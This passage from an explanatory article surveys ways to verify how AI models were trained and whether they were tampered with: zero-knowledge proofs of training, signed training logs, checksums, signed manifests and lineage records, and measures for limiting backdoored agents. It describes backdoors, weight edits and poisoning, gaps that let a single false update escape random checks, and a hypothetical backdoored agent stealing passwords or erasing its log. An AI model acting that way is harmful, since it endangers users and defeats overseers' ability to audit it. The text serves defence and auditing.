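The obstacle is the computation needed to produce a proof. The table uses figures collected by Xia, Xu and Wang (*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, 2026) and by Liang, Guo and colleagues (*zkLLMPoT*, 2026). Abbaszadeh and colleagues built Kaizen.

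| System | Largest model | What one proof covers | Time to produce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaizen | Image network, 10.1 million weights | One training step | 882 seconds |
| VeriLoRA | Language model, 13 billion weights | One step of fine-tuning a small add-on | 249 seconds |
| zkLLMPoT | Language model, 13 billion weights | A score on texts chosen by an auditor | 131 seconds |

At Kaizen's speed, proving 10,000 steps one after another would take 102 days. VeriLoRA would need about 69 hours to prove 1,000 steps on the largest model, roughly a thousand times as long as the fine-tuning itself. According to Xia and colleagues, proving one such step for a model with 7 billion weights also uses about 2.9 terabytes of graphics memory in total, so the program has to work through the model one layer at a time.

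VeriLoRA can handle large models because the fine-tuning leaves the original weights fixed and trains only a small set of additional ones. Its proof shows that the trainer fine-tuned a particular original model, but not how that model was made. The proof would still be valid if an attacker had already written a backdoor into the original.

zkLLMPoT doesn't prove any training steps. The trainer commits to the finished weights, the auditor chooses some texts, and the trainer proves what score the model achieves on them. This order stops the trainer from adapting the model to the test. But a backdoored model also scores normally on texts without the trigger, so the proof offers little protection against backdoors. Liang and colleagues themselves warn against reading such a certificate as a broader guarantee of a model's safety or provenance. Their 131 seconds is also an estimate, which adds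 up separate measurements of the main operations.

Another problem is that these proofs use whole-number arithmetic. In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026) object that the proofs therefore cover a converted version of the calculation, not the one that graphics processors perform in ordinary training. Their paper proposes a design that would check the real calculation in the largest training runs.

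In this design, the trainer publishes hashes of the data, starting weights and architecture before training begins, and hashes of selected intermediate results at every step. A device controlled by the auditor records hashes of the traffic between machines, so that the trainer can't invent a training run. The auditor then picks steps to challenge. The trainer recomputes them and proves that a random sample of the values matches the published hashes.

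This requires calculations that give exactly the same result every time. Enforcing this slowed training by 1.6 to 8.2 per cent on a model with 7 billion weights. For a model with 405 billion weights, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that the whole scheme would add about 2 to 10 per cent to the cost of training. That estimate excludes one common way of splitting a model across processors. For that method, existing techniques for making results repeatable reduce communication speed by 64 to 89 per cent.

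They think a working demonstration is possible within about three years, but they list 13 unsolved problems. The design also leaves out reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which someone could still add a backdoor.

Regulators can't yet rely on such proofs. The EU AI Act uses a threshold of about 10²⁵ training operations to identify general-purpose models with systemic risk, but Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues note that enforcement depends on what developers report about their own training.

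A trainer also has to decide how much to disclose. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) points out that proofs of training hide the data and the weights but usually reveal the training procedure, which is often a trade secret. The design by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues would also hide the model's architecture.

### A signed log of the training

Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, offer a less demanding method with weaker guarantees. A program runs alongside training and keeps a signed, append-only log. Each entry contains fingerprints of the data used in one update and of the weights before and after it. The program also picks 1 per cent of the updates at random and repeats them exactly. On a language model with 2 billion weights, the method increased training time by at most 19 per cent and memory use by at most 11 per cent.

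If someone changes the weights between two updates, the fingerprint at the end of one entry should no longer match the one at the start of the next. Recording the edit as if it were an ordinary update would avoid that mismatch, and only a repeat of that update would then expose it. With n false updates, the chance of repeating at least one is

1 − 0.99ⁿ

A verifier that repeats a random 1 per cent of training updates has about a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one of 300 false updates, but only a 1 per cent chance of catching a single false update. Liu and Sharma report near-certain detection of poisoning attacks, which affect many updates, but a weight edit needs only one. The verifier could reduce the risk of missing such an edit by always repeating the last few updates, since an edit made earlier would have to survive the rest of the training.

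Liu and Sharma also tried to change a finished model with 100 million weights without changing its fingerprint. They could alter its answers to chosen texts, but the fingerprint check detected every altered version. This is encouraging, but the fingerprint retains only part of the information in the weights, so in exact arithmetic some edits would leave it unchanged. A signed checksum of the complete final weights would detect those edits too.

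The log is also only as trustworthy as the program that signs it. In the practical version, this program runs on the trainer's computer, with its code scrambled to protect the signing method. Liu and Sharma assume the trainer can't copy, imitate or alter the program.

Xia and colleagues mention two other approaches. Protected hardware is fast but requires trust in the chip's manufacturer, and having several providers repeat the same work requires at least one of them to be honest.

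### What checksums, signatures and lineage records establish

Most users today can at best check that a file is the one its publisher released. A checksum is a hash of the file, so changing even one weight produces a different checksum. A signed manifest lists the checksums of all the model's files and carries a digital signature. A lineage record names the model a version was made from and describes the changes.

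Suppose a developer finishes training a model on Monday, signs its manifest on Wednesday and uploads the model. A customer downloads it on Friday. The table shows what each method would reveal about three kinds of tampering.

| What happens | Checksum on the download page | Signed manifest | Lineage record |
|---|---|---|---|
| On Thursday, an intruder at the model hub changes a weight | Doesn't match, unless the intruder replaces it too | The files no longer match the signed list | Names the original to restore |
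| On Tuesday, an employee edits the weights before the developer signs | Matches | Valid | Reveals nothing, unless it includes a checksum from Monday |
| A stranger edits a copy and signs it with their own key | Matches | Valid, but under the stranger's name | Names a model for comparison, if the stranger tells the truth |

As Tanveer notes, a checksum is useful only if the customer has a trustworthy way to get the expected value. A signature solves that problem when the customer knows whose signature to expect. In the PoisonGPT case, a signature from "EleuterAI" would have been valid, and only a careful reader would have noticed the missing "h".

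Signing can't reveal a dishonest developer, because the developer chooses what to sign, but it identifies who released the file, which could help an investigator later. An edit made between training and signing is easier to catch. If the training system records a checksum as soon as training ends, and someone without access to the weights keeps it, the developer can check the file against it before signing.

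### Recommendations to model hubs

Zeng and colleagues want hubs and vendors to do more than identify the uploader. They recommend that hubs use AI agents to audit the weights of every model they host and compare each modified version with its declared original. Hubs should also show where a model came from and whether it has passed an audit before anyone downloads it or uses it through an online service. Zeng and colleagues also recommend testing agent software with backdoored models, since existing tests may cover only malicious instructions in the input.

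Hubs don't have to follow these proposals. Comparing a model with its declared original seems the most useful, because it lets others check the uploader's account of the model. Displaying an audit result is riskier, because audits can be wrong and users may read "passed" as "safe".

Zeng and colleagues want model hubs to state that third-party models may be unsafe even after an audit. They tell users to treat audits as "evidence, not guarantees", because a model can pass every test and then misbehave on a trigger that nobody tried. A model's popularity doesn't show that it is safe either. They advise companies to prefer official releases whose origin they can trace, and to ask vendors which model they started from, what they changed and what they found in their audits.

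### Limiting what a backdoored model can do

If a backdoor remains, the damage it can do depends largely on what the system around the model allows. A language model only produces text. As Tanveer explains, the agent software decides whether to treat that text as a command, reject it, ask for permission or carry it out.

The text that Lazarus produces is short, but a short command can start a much larger program. Zeng and colleagues conclude that an agent's permissions, rather than the size of the edit, limit the damage. They recommend keeping passwords, sensitive files and live business systems out of the agent's reach unless it needs them for the task.

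If an agent that repairs failing software tests runs with an employee's full access, a backdoor could make it read that employee's passwords and send them to an attacker. If the agent can work only on a copy of one project and has no network connection, it can't reach those passwords or send them out. It could still put harmful code into the project, and that code might run later with more access, so somebody has to review the agent's changes before the company uses them.

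Zeng and colleagues recommend requiring a person's approval before an agent runs commands, changes files or sends data outside the company. That person can stop a harmful action only if they understand the request. A subtle weakness in a long piece of code is much harder to spot than an obviously strange command, and people who approve hundreds of routine requests may stop reading them closely.

They also recommend logging the agent's commands, file changes and network connections. A log can show what happened and help an investigator find the trigger, though it doesn't prevent the first harmful action. The agent should not be able to alter the log, because a backdoored agent could erase the evidence.

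These measures do less for a model whose answer is itself the harmful result. An image filter can approve a forbidden picture, and a face-recognition system can let in an impostor, without any passwords or network access. The owner can limit the damage only by checking some of the decisions another way, for example by having a person review a sample of the approved images or requiring an entry card as well as a face. A sample may well miss a trigger that an attacker uses only once, so if a single wrong answer would be serious, the second check has to apply to every decision.
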